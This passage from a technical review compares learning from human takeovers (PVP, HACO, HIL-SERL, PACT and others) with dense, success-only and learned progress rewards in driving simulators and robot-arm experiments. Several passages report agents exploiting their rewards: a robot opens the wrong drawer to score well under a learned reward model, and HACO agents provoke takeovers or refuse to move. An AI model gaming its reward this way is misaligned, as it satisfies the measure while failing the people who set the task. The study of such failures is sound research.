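| End of the attempt | +10 for arriving or −5 for leaving the road, in place of the other parts |

At 36 km/h, a car covers one metre per step, so it earns 1 for progress. If the maximum speed is 80 km/h, it earns another 0.045 for speed. Driving twice as fast doubles both amounts, so the speed reward has almost the same effect as raising the progress reward by 4.5%.

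If the car has 300 metres to go and $\gamma$ is 0.99, progress and speed are worth about 99 in total, and arrival only $10 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 0.5$. Waiting one second for a gap in the traffic loses the car about 10, because discounting shrinks everything that follows. The penalty for a brief collision is smaller than that. (Peng and colleagues give the crash penalty as 1 in one place and list a weight of 5 in another.) A car that clips a cone without slowing down can therefore earn more than one that stops for it. Collisions don't end the attempt, so the car still counts as a success if it then arrives.

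The progress part resembles potential-based shaping, with distance along the route as the potential. But it leaves out the discount factor, and the car keeps its credit when an attempt ends, so Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Li and colleagues found progress to be the most important part of the reward and left more careful reward design to future work.

### Proxy Value Propagation

The method that Peng and colleagues developed, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), uses no reward. A person watches the car on a screen and holds down a button to take over. At each step of a takeover, the system records the person's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken. Training then pushes the Q-value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1 by minimising

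$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

These labels cover only the states where the person took over. Temporal-difference learning, which moves each predicted value towards the discounted value of what comes next, spreads them to other states. With the reward removed, it minimises

$$\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

on every recorded step, including those where the agent drove without interruption. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values.

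Suppose the car is heading for a parked van and the person steers left. Steering left gets a value of +1 and driving straight on gets −1. The action one step earlier led to a state whose best action is worth 1, so its value moves towards 0.99. The value of the action ten steps before the takeover moves towards 0.90. Only the +1 spreads backwards, because the update uses the value of the best next action. The agent therefore learns to avoid driving straight on near the van, but the method doesn't penalise the approach to the van unless the person took over there too.

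Like HIL-SERL, PVP oversamples human steps so that they make up half of each training batch. Otherwise the agent forgets brief but essential human actions, such as accelerating at the start. Peng and colleagues also removed random variation from the agent's actions, because people found a jittery car exhausting to supervise.

### Results in MetaDrive

The dense-reward agents used the standard algorithms SAC, PPO and TD3. The other correction methods in the table are HG-DAgger, HACO (the forerunner of PVP) and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which imitates human actions with extra weight on takeovers. The person used a keyboard, and the agents were tested on roads they hadn't seen.

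| Training | Total steps | Human steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test trip | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, dense reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| PPO, dense reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| TD3, dense reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 1.46 | 0.47 |
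| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| PVP with dense reward | 40,000 | 12,800 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

PVP reached the highest success rate with one twenty-fifth of the steps. Its lead over SAC is too small to be meaningful, since SAC's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs. The comparison with TD3 is more informative because PVP is a modified version of TD3. PVP's success rate was 0.86 ± 0.04, compared with 0.70 ± 0.09 for TD3.

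Most of the large difference in crashes during training comes from how long each agent trained. PVP had 1.9 crashes per 1,000 steps, compared with 1.7 for TD3, 2.8 for SAC and 24 for PPO. After training, the TD3 agent crashed about half as often per trip as the PVP agent, although it reached its destination less often.

The safety of training depends heavily on the person. Peng and colleagues prove that the share of steps with an undesired action is at most $\kappa + \epsilon\psi$, where $\kappa$ is the share of steps on which the person misses an undesired action by the agent, $\epsilon$ is the person's own error rate, and $\psi$ is the share of steps the person controls. If $\kappa$ is 0.1%, $\epsilon$ is 0.2% and $\psi$ is 37%, the limit is about 70 undesired actions in 40,000 steps. The control device also matters. PVP training with a steering wheel caused 12 crashes and produced agents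 that succeeded on 81% of test trips, while training with a gamepad caused 21 crashes and produced agents that succeeded on 92%.

A person needs a little over an hour to supervise 40,000 steps, including 24 minutes of steering. MetaDrive can run unsupervised at up to 300 steps per second on an ordinary computer, so it can simulate a million steps in just under an hour, not counting the time for learning. The extra practice that the dense reward requires is therefore a minor drawback in simulation. A real car would need about 28 hours to drive a million steps, and thousands of crashes would be unacceptable.

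Five students with driving licences and gaming experience also rated the four correction methods from 1 to 5, in random order. PVP scored 4.8 for following their intentions, 4.8 for performance and 4.7 for lack of stress. For lack of stress, IWR scored 4.5 and HACO 2.3. The students did not rate cars trained on the dense reward, so their ratings can't be used to compare corrections with that reward.

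### CARLA and two games

The gap was wider in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, where the agent received a bird's-eye image of the road. PVP reached the destination on 73% of trips after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them taken by a human. After a million steps of training on dense rewards, PPO and TD3 still never reached it, covering on average 24% and 11% of the route, respectively. Even the weaker correction methods succeeded on 40% to 60% of trips.

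An earlier experiment suggests that the zeros depend partly on the set-up. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained PPO in one CARLA town for 500,000 steps and tested it in another. PPO reached its destination on 35% of trips, the same rate as HACO after 8,000 steps. HACO's agent committed 12 safety violations, compared with 81 for PPO.

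Using PVP, Peng and colleagues trained an agent to drive in Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes. Training took 20,000 steps, of which a human controlled 1,200. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform about as well. PVP also solved a small grid game in which the agent has to open a door to reach its goal, while a standard algorithm failed. That game rewards only success, so the result doesn't show how corrections compare with dense rewards.

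### Giving the agent both signals

Peng and colleagues also added the dense reward to PVP. Its success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in MetaDrive and from 0.73 to 0.47 in CARLA. They suggest the reward may not match what people want.

In MetaDrive, the agent that received the dense reward also collected less of it in testing, 319 per trip compared with 354 for the agent without it. A mismatch between the reward and human preferences would more naturally produce an agent with a high reward and poor driving, so the problem may instead be the reward's scale. PVP's labels pull Q-values towards +1 and −1, but a car with 300 metres to go can expect around 100 from the dense reward. Unless the experimenters rescaled the reward, the two parts of the training objective would have required very different values for the same action.

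Each combined agent also had only one training run. Adding this reward to this algorithm did not help in this experiment, but a rescaled reward, or one built from a potential function, might.

### How much the contest proves

The dense reward in the comparison was the simulator's default. Peng and Zhou co-wrote the MetaDrive paper, the PVP paper, and every other paper whose driving experiments are described here, so one research group supplied both the reward and the method that beat it. The human corrections took about an hour, and nobody spent a comparable amount of time improving the reward. The group's papers also describe the reward inconsistently. The PVP and HACO papers report identical SAC and PPO results, but one gives the arrival reward as 10 and the other as 20.

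More training on the default reward would probably not have changed much. For later experiments, the group trained PPO agents for 20 million steps, and they succeeded on 80% to 83% of trips, compared with 95% to 98% for people. The choice of algorithm and settings matters more. In the *MetaDrive* paper, SAC with a crash penalty reached a success rate of 0.80 after 500,000 steps, while PPO reached only 0.21.

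Many of the correction results come from a single run, because human time is scarce. Peng and colleagues also reported the agent's best saved version from each run. If ten versions each had a true success rate of 0.80 and drove 100 test trips, the best would score about 0.86 on average by luck alone. Reporting the best version therefore favours every arm, but especially those whose performance fluctuates.

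The people who gave corrections also knew the goal and how the experimenters would measure success. The dense-reward agents were trained on a proxy for success that gives arrival very little weight. SAC earned more dense reward per test trip than PVP (387 compared with 354) but arrived slightly less often. Part of PVP's advantage may therefore come from a better description of the task, which a better reward could also have supplied.

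Corrections alone were not enough to beat dense rewards. In MetaDrive, HG-DAgger, IWR and HACO all did worse than every dense-reward agent, even though HG-DAgger used almost three times as many human steps as PVP. When Peng and colleagues removed temporal-difference learning from PVP, its success rate fell to 0.22. PVP's result is therefore evidence for its particular way of using corrections. An engineer who collects takeovers and trains an agent only to imitate them might do better with the default reward.

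### HACO and the cost of a takeover

HACO, short for Human-AI Copilot Optimization, also raises the value of the person's action above that of the overridden one, but puts no limits on the values. It adds a cost at the first step of each takeover,

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\cos(a_n,a_h)$$

where $\cos(a_n,a_h)$ measures how closely the two actions point in the same direction. If the agent and the person do nearly the same thing, the cost is close to 0. If they do opposite things, it is 2.

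To test whether the cost needs this form, Li and colleagues trained one agent without any cost and another with a constant cost of 1 per takeover. The first provoked takeovers by driving straight at the edge of the road, and the second never left its starting point. Both had a success rate of zero. The constant cost is close to RLIF's reward of −1, and the stationary car resembles the lander that avoided stops by staying away from the ground. Li and colleagues attribute the constant cost's failure to timing. People react late, so it can penalize an action that was already correcting the mistake, whereas the cosine cost is small whenever the agent and the person agree.

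HACO succeeded on 83% of trips when the person took over briefly and often, compared with 40% in a run where takeovers were rare and long. People usually slowed the car to get it out of danger, so the agent learned to drive slowly and give way often at junctions.

HACO's 83% success rate took 30,000 steps, about 8,300 of them under human control, and roughly 50 minutes with a steering wheel. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO again, it succeeded on 36% of trips with a wheel, 14% with a keyboard and none with a gamepad. They attribute the gamepad failure to people pushing the stick to its limits, which drives HACO's unbounded values towards extreme actions. That doesn't explain why success with a wheel fell from 83% to 36%. Evidently, results for the same correction method can differ more between experiments than results for the best correction and dense-reward agents do.

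### Later versions

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried to learn more from each takeover. Their interface draws the path the car would follow over the next second if it repeated its current action, so the person can step in before the car reaches danger. The algorithm then assumes that the person would prefer the same correction in the next few predicted states, and trains the policy to favour it there. Four predicted states worked best in MetaDrive. With fewer, the agent learned too little about the danger ahead, and with more, the copied correction no longer suited the situation.

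With a real person supervising, this method succeeded on 76% of trips after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. PVP reached 46% in the same number of steps. PVP therefore needed the full hour of supervision to reach 86%, and a shorter session would have left it well behind the dense-reward agents.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) applied PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, adding an imitation term so that the policy also copies the person's actions directly. Each robot learned within 15 minutes, from about 2,000 steps. In a corridor, the trained robot avoided static obstacles in 85% of trials and a walking person in 90%. A robot trained only to imitate the same amount of demonstration data succeeded in 50% and 45%. In another task, the four-legged robot had to follow a person who turned sharply, which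 nobody had done during training. It succeeded in all 20 trials, and the imitation-only robot succeeded in none. The experiments on real robots did not test training with a dense reward, so they establish that the method works outside a simulator and that takeovers beat plain imitation, but not that takeovers beat a good reward.

### What simulated correctors can establish

Human supervisors are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with a trained policy and a rule for when it takes over. In MetaDrive, Cai and colleagues used a policy that took over whenever the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow. They also ran the same methods with real people, a rare check on how well the policy substitutes for them.

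| Method | Success with a real person | Success with a simulated corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preferences | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| PVP | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| IWR | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| HACO | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The agents trained for 10,000 steps, except that the predictive method needed only 6,000 with the simulated corrector. Every method did better with the simulated corrector than with human correctors, even though it drove worse, with a success rate of 0.83 compared with 0.95 for people. This is probably because it applies the same rule every time and never gets tired or distracted. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same, though HACO overtook IWR.

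Simulated correctors are therefore useful for comparing algorithms, because a researcher can repeat runs many times and vary one property at a time, such as how late the corrections arrive. But the success rates measured with them are probably too optimistic, and simulations don't show how tiring or difficult the job would be for a person.

They are even less suited to showing that corrections can replace rewards. Cai and colleagues' simulated driver had trained for 20 million steps on a reward with safety constraints. In their two robot-arm tasks, wiping a table and fitting a metal ring over a peg, the correcting program took over when the predicted reward fell below a threshold. The learning agent never saw the reward, but the corrections contained information from it. If a designer has a reward good enough to train such a corrector, the agent could train on that reward directly.

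### Corrections against other kinds of feedback

People can also compare two attempts or rate one, which may be a better use of their time than making corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of features. A correction shows only that the corrected path is at least as good as the agent's path from the same starting state, while a comparison can rank any two paths. The set of all possible comparisons therefore leaves strictly less doubt about the weights than the set of all possible corrections. For example, if a road's surface is the same whatever the driver does, corrections on that road can't reveal how much the surface matters, but a comparison with a trip on another road can. The result assumes that every possible comparison or correction is available,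 but a real person has time to give only a small fraction of either.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison with simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. They tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar states and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. To produce a correction, the program returned to the start of a segment of up to 50 steps, let an expert policy act from there, and kept the result only if it earned more reward than the original. A reward model learned from these corrections to score the expert's version higher, and its scores served as intermediate rewards for training a new agent.

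Descriptions were usually the most effective type of feedback, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Comparisons often did no better than other types of feedback. In some environments, such as those with the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, every learned reward did clearly worse than the true dense reward. This is expected because Metz and colleagues scored agents by that same reward, whereas the MetaDrive contest scored them by arrivals, which the dense reward only approximates.

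Reward models trained on corrections agreed less with the true reward than those trained on ratings or comparisons, because they learned from what the expert did rather than from the reward itself. But agreement was a poor predictor of the new agent's performance. Moderate noise in the corrections sometimes helped, perhaps because it kept the model from putting too much weight on nearly identical pairs.

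The experiment used 10,000 answers of each type, but the types require different amounts of human effort. A person can make a comparison with one click. Ten thousand corrections of 50 steps each would require 500,000 steps of expert control, more than thirty times what PVP needed in MetaDrive. For many of the walking robots, a person could not provide corrections at all, because nobody can steer each joint of a simulated body by hand.

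## Robot experiments: corrections, success-only rewards and learned progress rewards

A robot arm is much easier to correct than a simulated walker because the operator moves the gripper with a 3D mouse and the arm's controller calculates how each joint should turn. Luo and colleagues used this set-up to test HIL-SERL on twelve tasks, and HIL-SERL has since become a common baseline for corrections on real arms.

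### HIL-SERL on twelve tasks

For almost every task, the team trained a success classifier to give the reward. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate on test images, but most attempts can last 100 or 200 steps, and a single false "success" rewards a failed attempt. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 failure images at random, about 10% of failed 100-step attempts would earn a reward, so the team collected extra examples of the classifiers' mistakes. An operator recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations, then supervised the arm's practice, taking over often at first and less as it improved.

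| Task | Training (hours) | Imitation success (%) | HIL-SERL success (%) | Seconds per attempt (imitation, HIL-SERL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 | 8.3, 4.8 |
| Press cable into clip | 1.25 | 95 | 100 | 7.2, 4.2 |
| Fit car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 | 41 | 100 | 20.3, 8.8 |
| Fit timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2 | 100 | 9.1, 7.2 |
| Flip object in pan | 1 | 46 | 100 | 3.9, 3.8 |
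| Average of all twelve tasks | – | 49.7 | 100 | 9.6, 5.4 |

On ten tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, which had as many attempts as HIL-SERL and roughly as many human takeovers. On the other two, the baseline learned only from demonstrations. Each policy had 100 test trials, so a policy that succeeded in all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Resets, pauses and computation took up much of the training time. The timing belt task, for example, took 108,000 steps at ten per second, which is three hours of movement in a six-hour session.

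On grasping tasks, besides rewarding success, Luo and colleagues added a small penalty for gripper actions so that the arm wouldn't open and close its gripper needlessly. This penalty gives no credit for progress.

### What the corrections contributed

Luo and colleagues removed the human help on three tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full HIL-SERL |
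|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 0 | 48 | 100 |
| Dashboard panel | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flipping | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The dashboard-panel task gives the best evidence for corrections. Two arms have to grip the panel, lift it, rotate it and line up several pins, and the agent never succeeded even with 200 demonstrations. The memory-card result is less clear, because IBRL, an algorithm that uses an imitation policy to suggest actions, reached 75% with 200 demonstrations. Better use of demonstrations might therefore close part of the gap between 48% and 100%.

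Flipping didn't need corrections, and live correction was impractical when the arm had to crack a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. Each attempt lasts at most 20 steps, or two seconds, so an operator has no time to step in usefully. Luo and colleagues gave the agent 30 demonstrations, and a person marked each attempt as a success or failure when it ended. After 75 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 100 trials, compared with 8% for a policy that copied 50 demonstrations. So a success-only reward can be enough when attempts are short and the agent already has demonstrations of roughly what to do.

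Luo and colleagues did not test a shaped reward in any of these experiments, so their results do not show that corrections are better than intermediate rewards. They do show that corrections can make a success-only reward work.

### Takeovers as intermediate rewards

HIL-SERL learns from the operator's actions during a takeover but doesn't treat the takeover as a sign that the preceding steps were bad. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for those steps. The penalty is 0.05 for the last step before a takeover, 0.03 for the step before it and 0.018 for the one before that. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 2. Only the first two takeovers in each attempt count, so the penalties total at most 0.2. An arm therefore has little to gain from avoiding takeovers if it fails the task as a result, unlike the lander that stayed away from the ground.

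Res-HIL also starts from a better policy, an imitation policy trained on 20 demonstrations. It freezes this policy and learns a small adjustment to each of its movements. The table gives success rates in per cent after ten minutes and at the end of training, which lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 minutes for the other tasks.

| Task | Frozen policy | HIL-SERL (10 min, end) | Res-HIL (10 min, end) |
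|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36 | 90, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28 | 30, 94 | 64, 96 |
| Lid into opening | 44 | 10, 84 | 50, 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 0, 0 | 66, 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 0, 0 | 92, 100 |

The lid has to go in one edge first to avoid damage. In the remaining 16% of its trials, HIL-SERL pushed the lid straight through the opening, which would have counted as success under a looser definition.

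On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached only 92% after 30 minutes, and the operator was still intervening. Removing the part of training that copies the operator's actions did more harm, leaving success at 20%. HIL-SERL does no such copying and still reached 100% on this task, so copying isn't essential for every method. It may matter more when the agent can only adjust a frozen policy.

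Penalising the steps before a takeover works best if operators step in promptly and consistently. In a test reported in *GAINS*, two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. Over half of the interventions varied by more than a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds. Res-HIL's three penalised steps cover only 0.43 seconds, so a late takeover could easily leave the mistake unpenalised. Operators may be more consistent when they are in control of a live robot than when they are watching videos.

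To handle this inconsistency, GAINS predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The reward is 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. Suppose a fast push returns 9 half the time and −1 the other half, while a slow push always returns 3. The fast push has the higher average, 4. But if the agent averages only the worst 70% of outcomes, the fast push scores about 1.9, so the agent chooses the slow push, which still scores 3.

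This caution helped on a simulated box-arranging task, where GAINS reached 94% success, well ahead of the other methods. On two easier simulated tasks, a method that imitates the better recorded actions did about as well. On a real arm, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF, which had learned a peg task from takeovers in its original tests, did poorly on the USB plug. According to the paper, this was because the operator's view was blocked, which probably made the takeovers late or inaccurate.

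### Finding the bad steps with a progress model

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method that uses a learned progress model to find the steps that led a human operator to take over. PACT trains the model on 20 demonstrations, labelling each image by how far through the demonstration it appears, so an image 40% of the way through is labelled 0.4. If estimated progress drops sharply before a takeover, PACT marks the steps from the start of the drop until progress recovers or the operator steps in.

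These steps matter because an operator's correction can make earlier bad actions look good. Suppose the arm grips a block badly, the operator fixes the grip, and the attempt succeeds. Q-learning passes the success reward back through the whole attempt, including the bad grip. This may be partly why Luo and colleagues warn that long takeovers inflate value estimates.

When the operator takes over, PACT compares the Q-values of the agent's action and the operator's action. If the agent's action has a value of 0.7 and the operator's has 0.5, the agent's action appears overvalued by 0.2. PACT then lowers the training target by 0.2 for the last marked step and by less for earlier ones, down to 0.01 for the first. If the operator's action already has the higher value, PACT leaves the targets unchanged. Lowering a target affects learning in the same way as giving that step a negative reward, so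 the progress model and the takeover together produce an intermediate reward.

On five real-robot tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. It also cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. The largest gain was on moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the operator's actions, but the lowered targets seem to matter more. After 30 minutes of training on an insertion task, success was 90% with both, 80% without the direct training and 60% without the lowered targets.

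PACT did not make the value estimates more accurate overall. In the marked steps, HIL-SERL overestimated the observed return by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15 and was further from the observed return on four of the five tasks. Its advantage therefore probably comes from discouraging bad actions rather than from estimating their value accurately. Liu and colleagues warn that the progress model may be inaccurate when a task involves repetition or moving backwards.

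### Corrections that are only roughly right

An operator who takes over may move the arm somewhere safe without showing a good way to finish the task. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the one it replaced, and trains the policy towards the first and away from the second. A learned weight controls how strongly the preference affects training. It rises where the operator's action has a higher Q-value than the policy's current one, and falls towards zero in states where the agent has been acting alone.

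| Method | Press bell (%) | Push ball (%) | Move sandbag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HACO | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| PVP, modified | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| HIL-SERL | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| SILRI | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| OHP-RL | 100 | 70 | 68 |

SILRI, which also imitates the operator, almost matched OHP-RL on the sandbag. When Mo and colleagues had the operator move the arm to a generally safe area instead of back towards a good path, SILRI's success fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. OHP-RL is less affected by rough corrections, but still works better with precise ones.

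It also needs the task reward. On the bell task, training on preferences alone succeeded in only 34% of trials. HACO, which receives no task reward, did worst on all three tasks. The modified version of PVP did much worse on the ball and sandbag than the original did in MetaDrive, so PVP's success at driving does not seem to transfer easily to robot arms.

### Programs that do the correcting

In Lin and colleagues' system, UniIntervene++, programs make most of the corrections. A learned scheduler chooses between the policy in training and two helpers, one that follows a recorded demonstration and one that runs a task program. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either helper and for letting any controller run too long. At regular intervals it has to let the policy act alone, because otherwise it might keep choosing the helpers and never collect evidence that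 the policy had improved.

The policies trained this way succeeded in 89.7% of trials across five tasks, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL. During training, the arm had help on 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the two programs, and people steered for under 1% of steps. As the policy for moving a ring improved from 0% to 88% success, its share of control grew from 36% to 91%.

Lin and colleagues removed the task program in two tasks, moving a ring and folding a towel, and success fell to 0% in both, the same as with no help at all. Without the demonstration-following helper, success was 50% on the ring task and 47% on the towel task. Choosing between the controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, instead of using the learned scheduler gave 75% and 80%, so the scheduler added less than the helpers.

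The task program relies on estimated object positions and knowledge of the task's steps. An engineer with this information could also write a reward for partial progress, but Lin and colleagues did not test one. Their result shows that engineering can replace most of an operator's steering, but not that engineering effort is more useful for corrections than for rewards.

### Learned progress rewards without corrections

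Learned progress rewards reduce the work of writing a reward for each task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use camera images, and often a written instruction, to estimate whether a robot is making progress, standing still or undoing earlier work.

According to *Event2Reward* (2026), one such model, Robometer, trains on expert demonstrations labelled by how far through the task each image is, on whether attempts succeeded, and on comparisons between attempts. Event2Reward adds evidence from failed and clumsy attempts by marking where progress stalls, reverses or recovers. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses estimated progress as a potential function for reward shaping, which should leave the best policy unchanged.

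The quality of the progress estimate affects how fast a robot learns and how well it finally performs. *SRPO* (2025) compares three progress rewards. A reward based on pixel similarity led to very slow learning. One based on ImageBind, a general-purpose model, was faster at first but stalled at around 85% success. The paper's own reward, which compares attempts using a world model's internal representations, outperformed both. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that off-the-shelf vision-language models often misjudge progress and handle spatial relationships poorly. Fine-tuning a model and dividing each task into stages led to faster learning than earlier rewards based on such models on Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks.

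A robot can learn to exploit errors in its reward even as its success rate rises. In *CriticHack* (2026), Jiaxuan Luo, Xingguo Xu and colleagues (not the HIL-SERL team) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the robot had succeeded, given at the end of each attempt. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed because the robot pulled out the upper drawer, which was already partly open, rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true success signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

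They also tried Robometer's recommended method, which rewards estimated progress at every step. This raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points. The method ends an attempt when Robometer classifies it as successful. In a related test, Robometer classified 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successful, but only 73% of real successes.

The cause is that most failures achieve very little, so opening the wrong drawer looks good by comparison. When training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, the ideal new probability of an attempt $\tau$ is

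$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is its probability before training, $r$ is its score, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% achieve nothing. If both kinds of opening score 0.6, the rest score 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the share of right-drawer attempts rises to 30% and that of wrong-drawer attempts to 25%. If opening the wrong drawer scored only 0.2, its share would fall to 11%.

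Ordinary checks of the reward model would probably miss this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, which looks reasonably accurate. But it scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Jiaxuan Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

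| Training reward | Opened the right drawer (%) | Failed by opening the wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Robometer with edited images | 18.3 | 10.8 |
| True success signal | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The edited images show all objects not mentioned in the instruction in their original places. If the robot opens the wrong drawer further, the edited image shows that drawer only as far open as it was at the start, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. Editing the images this way is straightforward in a simulator, but a robot training in a real room would need a way to edit images of its surroundings.

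An operator would probably have noticed the wrong drawer opening and taken over, but these experiments had no operator. Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation*, used takeovers to correct the reward model. Their system, ARHI, starts with a reward from a vision-language model and makes small updates to it whenever people intervene. Across six real tasks, ARHI needed 28.0% less human effort than the methods they compared it with, and its performance fell by 47.6% less when conditions changed after training. ARHI relies on fresh human judgements, as does the usual remedy for over-optimising a learned reward.

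### Adding a progress reward to corrections

*TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring what a progress reward adds when an operator is already giving corrections. The team built detailed simulations of five laboratory tasks, such as moving a tube into a centrifuge and using a pipette. The simulator tracks when the gripper touches a tube and how deep the tube is in its holder, so it can label simulated images with the progress made. The team trained a visual model on these images and a small set of hand-labelled real ones, then used its progress estimates to reward the real robot.

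The system records the steps completed and the furthest progress so far, and turns this into a potential that returns to zero when the attempt ends. If the robot pushes a tube in, pulls it out and pushes it back to the same depth, it earns no extra credit, but it isn't penalised for pulling the tube out. A simple distance potential, by contrast, penalises an arm for lifting a stuck memory card before trying again.

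| Training on the real robot | Reward | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TwinBridge, after training in simulation | Progress and outcome | 98 |
| TwinBridge, no earlier training in simulation | Progress and outcome | 92 |
| HG-DAgger | None | 76 |
| HIL-ConRFT | Outcome only | 44 |
| HIL-SERL | Outcome only | 4 |

The most useful comparison is between the 92% and 44% results, because both methods use the same learning framework, receive human corrections and start without a simulation-trained policy, but only TwinBridge gets the progress reward. The gap in success rates was largest for removing the lid of a Petri dish and for pipetting, where success rose from 20% to 90%.

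Each figure covers the last ten training attempts on each of the five tasks, or 50 attempts. The difference between 46 and 22 successes is too large to be explained by chance in those attempts, but results could vary more between repeated training runs. TwinBridge trained for at most 25 minutes per task, while Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for at least an hour. The experiment therefore shows that a progress reward can greatly speed up learning, but not that a success-only reward would fail with more practice. The 25 minutes exclude the time spent building the simulations and labelling images.

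HG-DAgger's 76% is further evidence that training time matters. Reinforcement learning with a success-only reward beat imitation on every task in Luo and colleagues' longer experiments, but imitation did better in these short sessions unless the reinforcement learner also received a progress reward.

### One baseline in six experiments

HIL-SERL's average success rate varies enormously between research teams.

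| Experiment | Tasks | HIL-SERL (%) | Best new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 | 100 | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | 84 | 90 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 58 | 83 |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 5 | 56 | 97 |
| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 50 | 79 |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 98 |

The tasks, robots and training times differ. Iavorskaia and colleagues, for example, stopped the cable task after 45 minutes, while Luo and colleagues trained the timing belt for six hours. Each team also knew its own method best and may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline. The new methods probably learn faster than HIL-SERL under the conditions their developers chose, but the table can't show which new method is best. Determining that would require testing them on the same tasks with the same time limit.

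The operator is another source of variation. An operator who knows which method is training may step in sooner or steer more helpfully for one than for another. Iavorskaia and colleagues tried to limit this by applying the same rule to every method, to intervene when failure, damage or an unrecoverable position seemed likely. But these comparisons did not test how results change with a less practised operator, and a method that works with expert corrections could do much worse with late or clumsy ones.

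The experiments also covered a limited range of conditions. In the memory-card task, the arm's starting position varied by only 4 cm in each horizontal direction. Luo and colleagues did not test HIL-SERL in unstructured surroundings, and they are unsure whether it would work on much longer tasks. Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks grew longer, and when success was difficult to recognise from the camera images.

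## Language-model experiments: step-by-step rewards and written corrections

When a language model solves a maths problem in writing, the state is the problem plus everything written so far, and each new step of the solution is an action. With an outcome reward, a solution with nine correct steps followed by one mistake gets the same 0 as nonsense. A process reward model avoids this by scoring every step. A written correction contains more information than a score because it can explain what went wrong.

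### Where step scores come from

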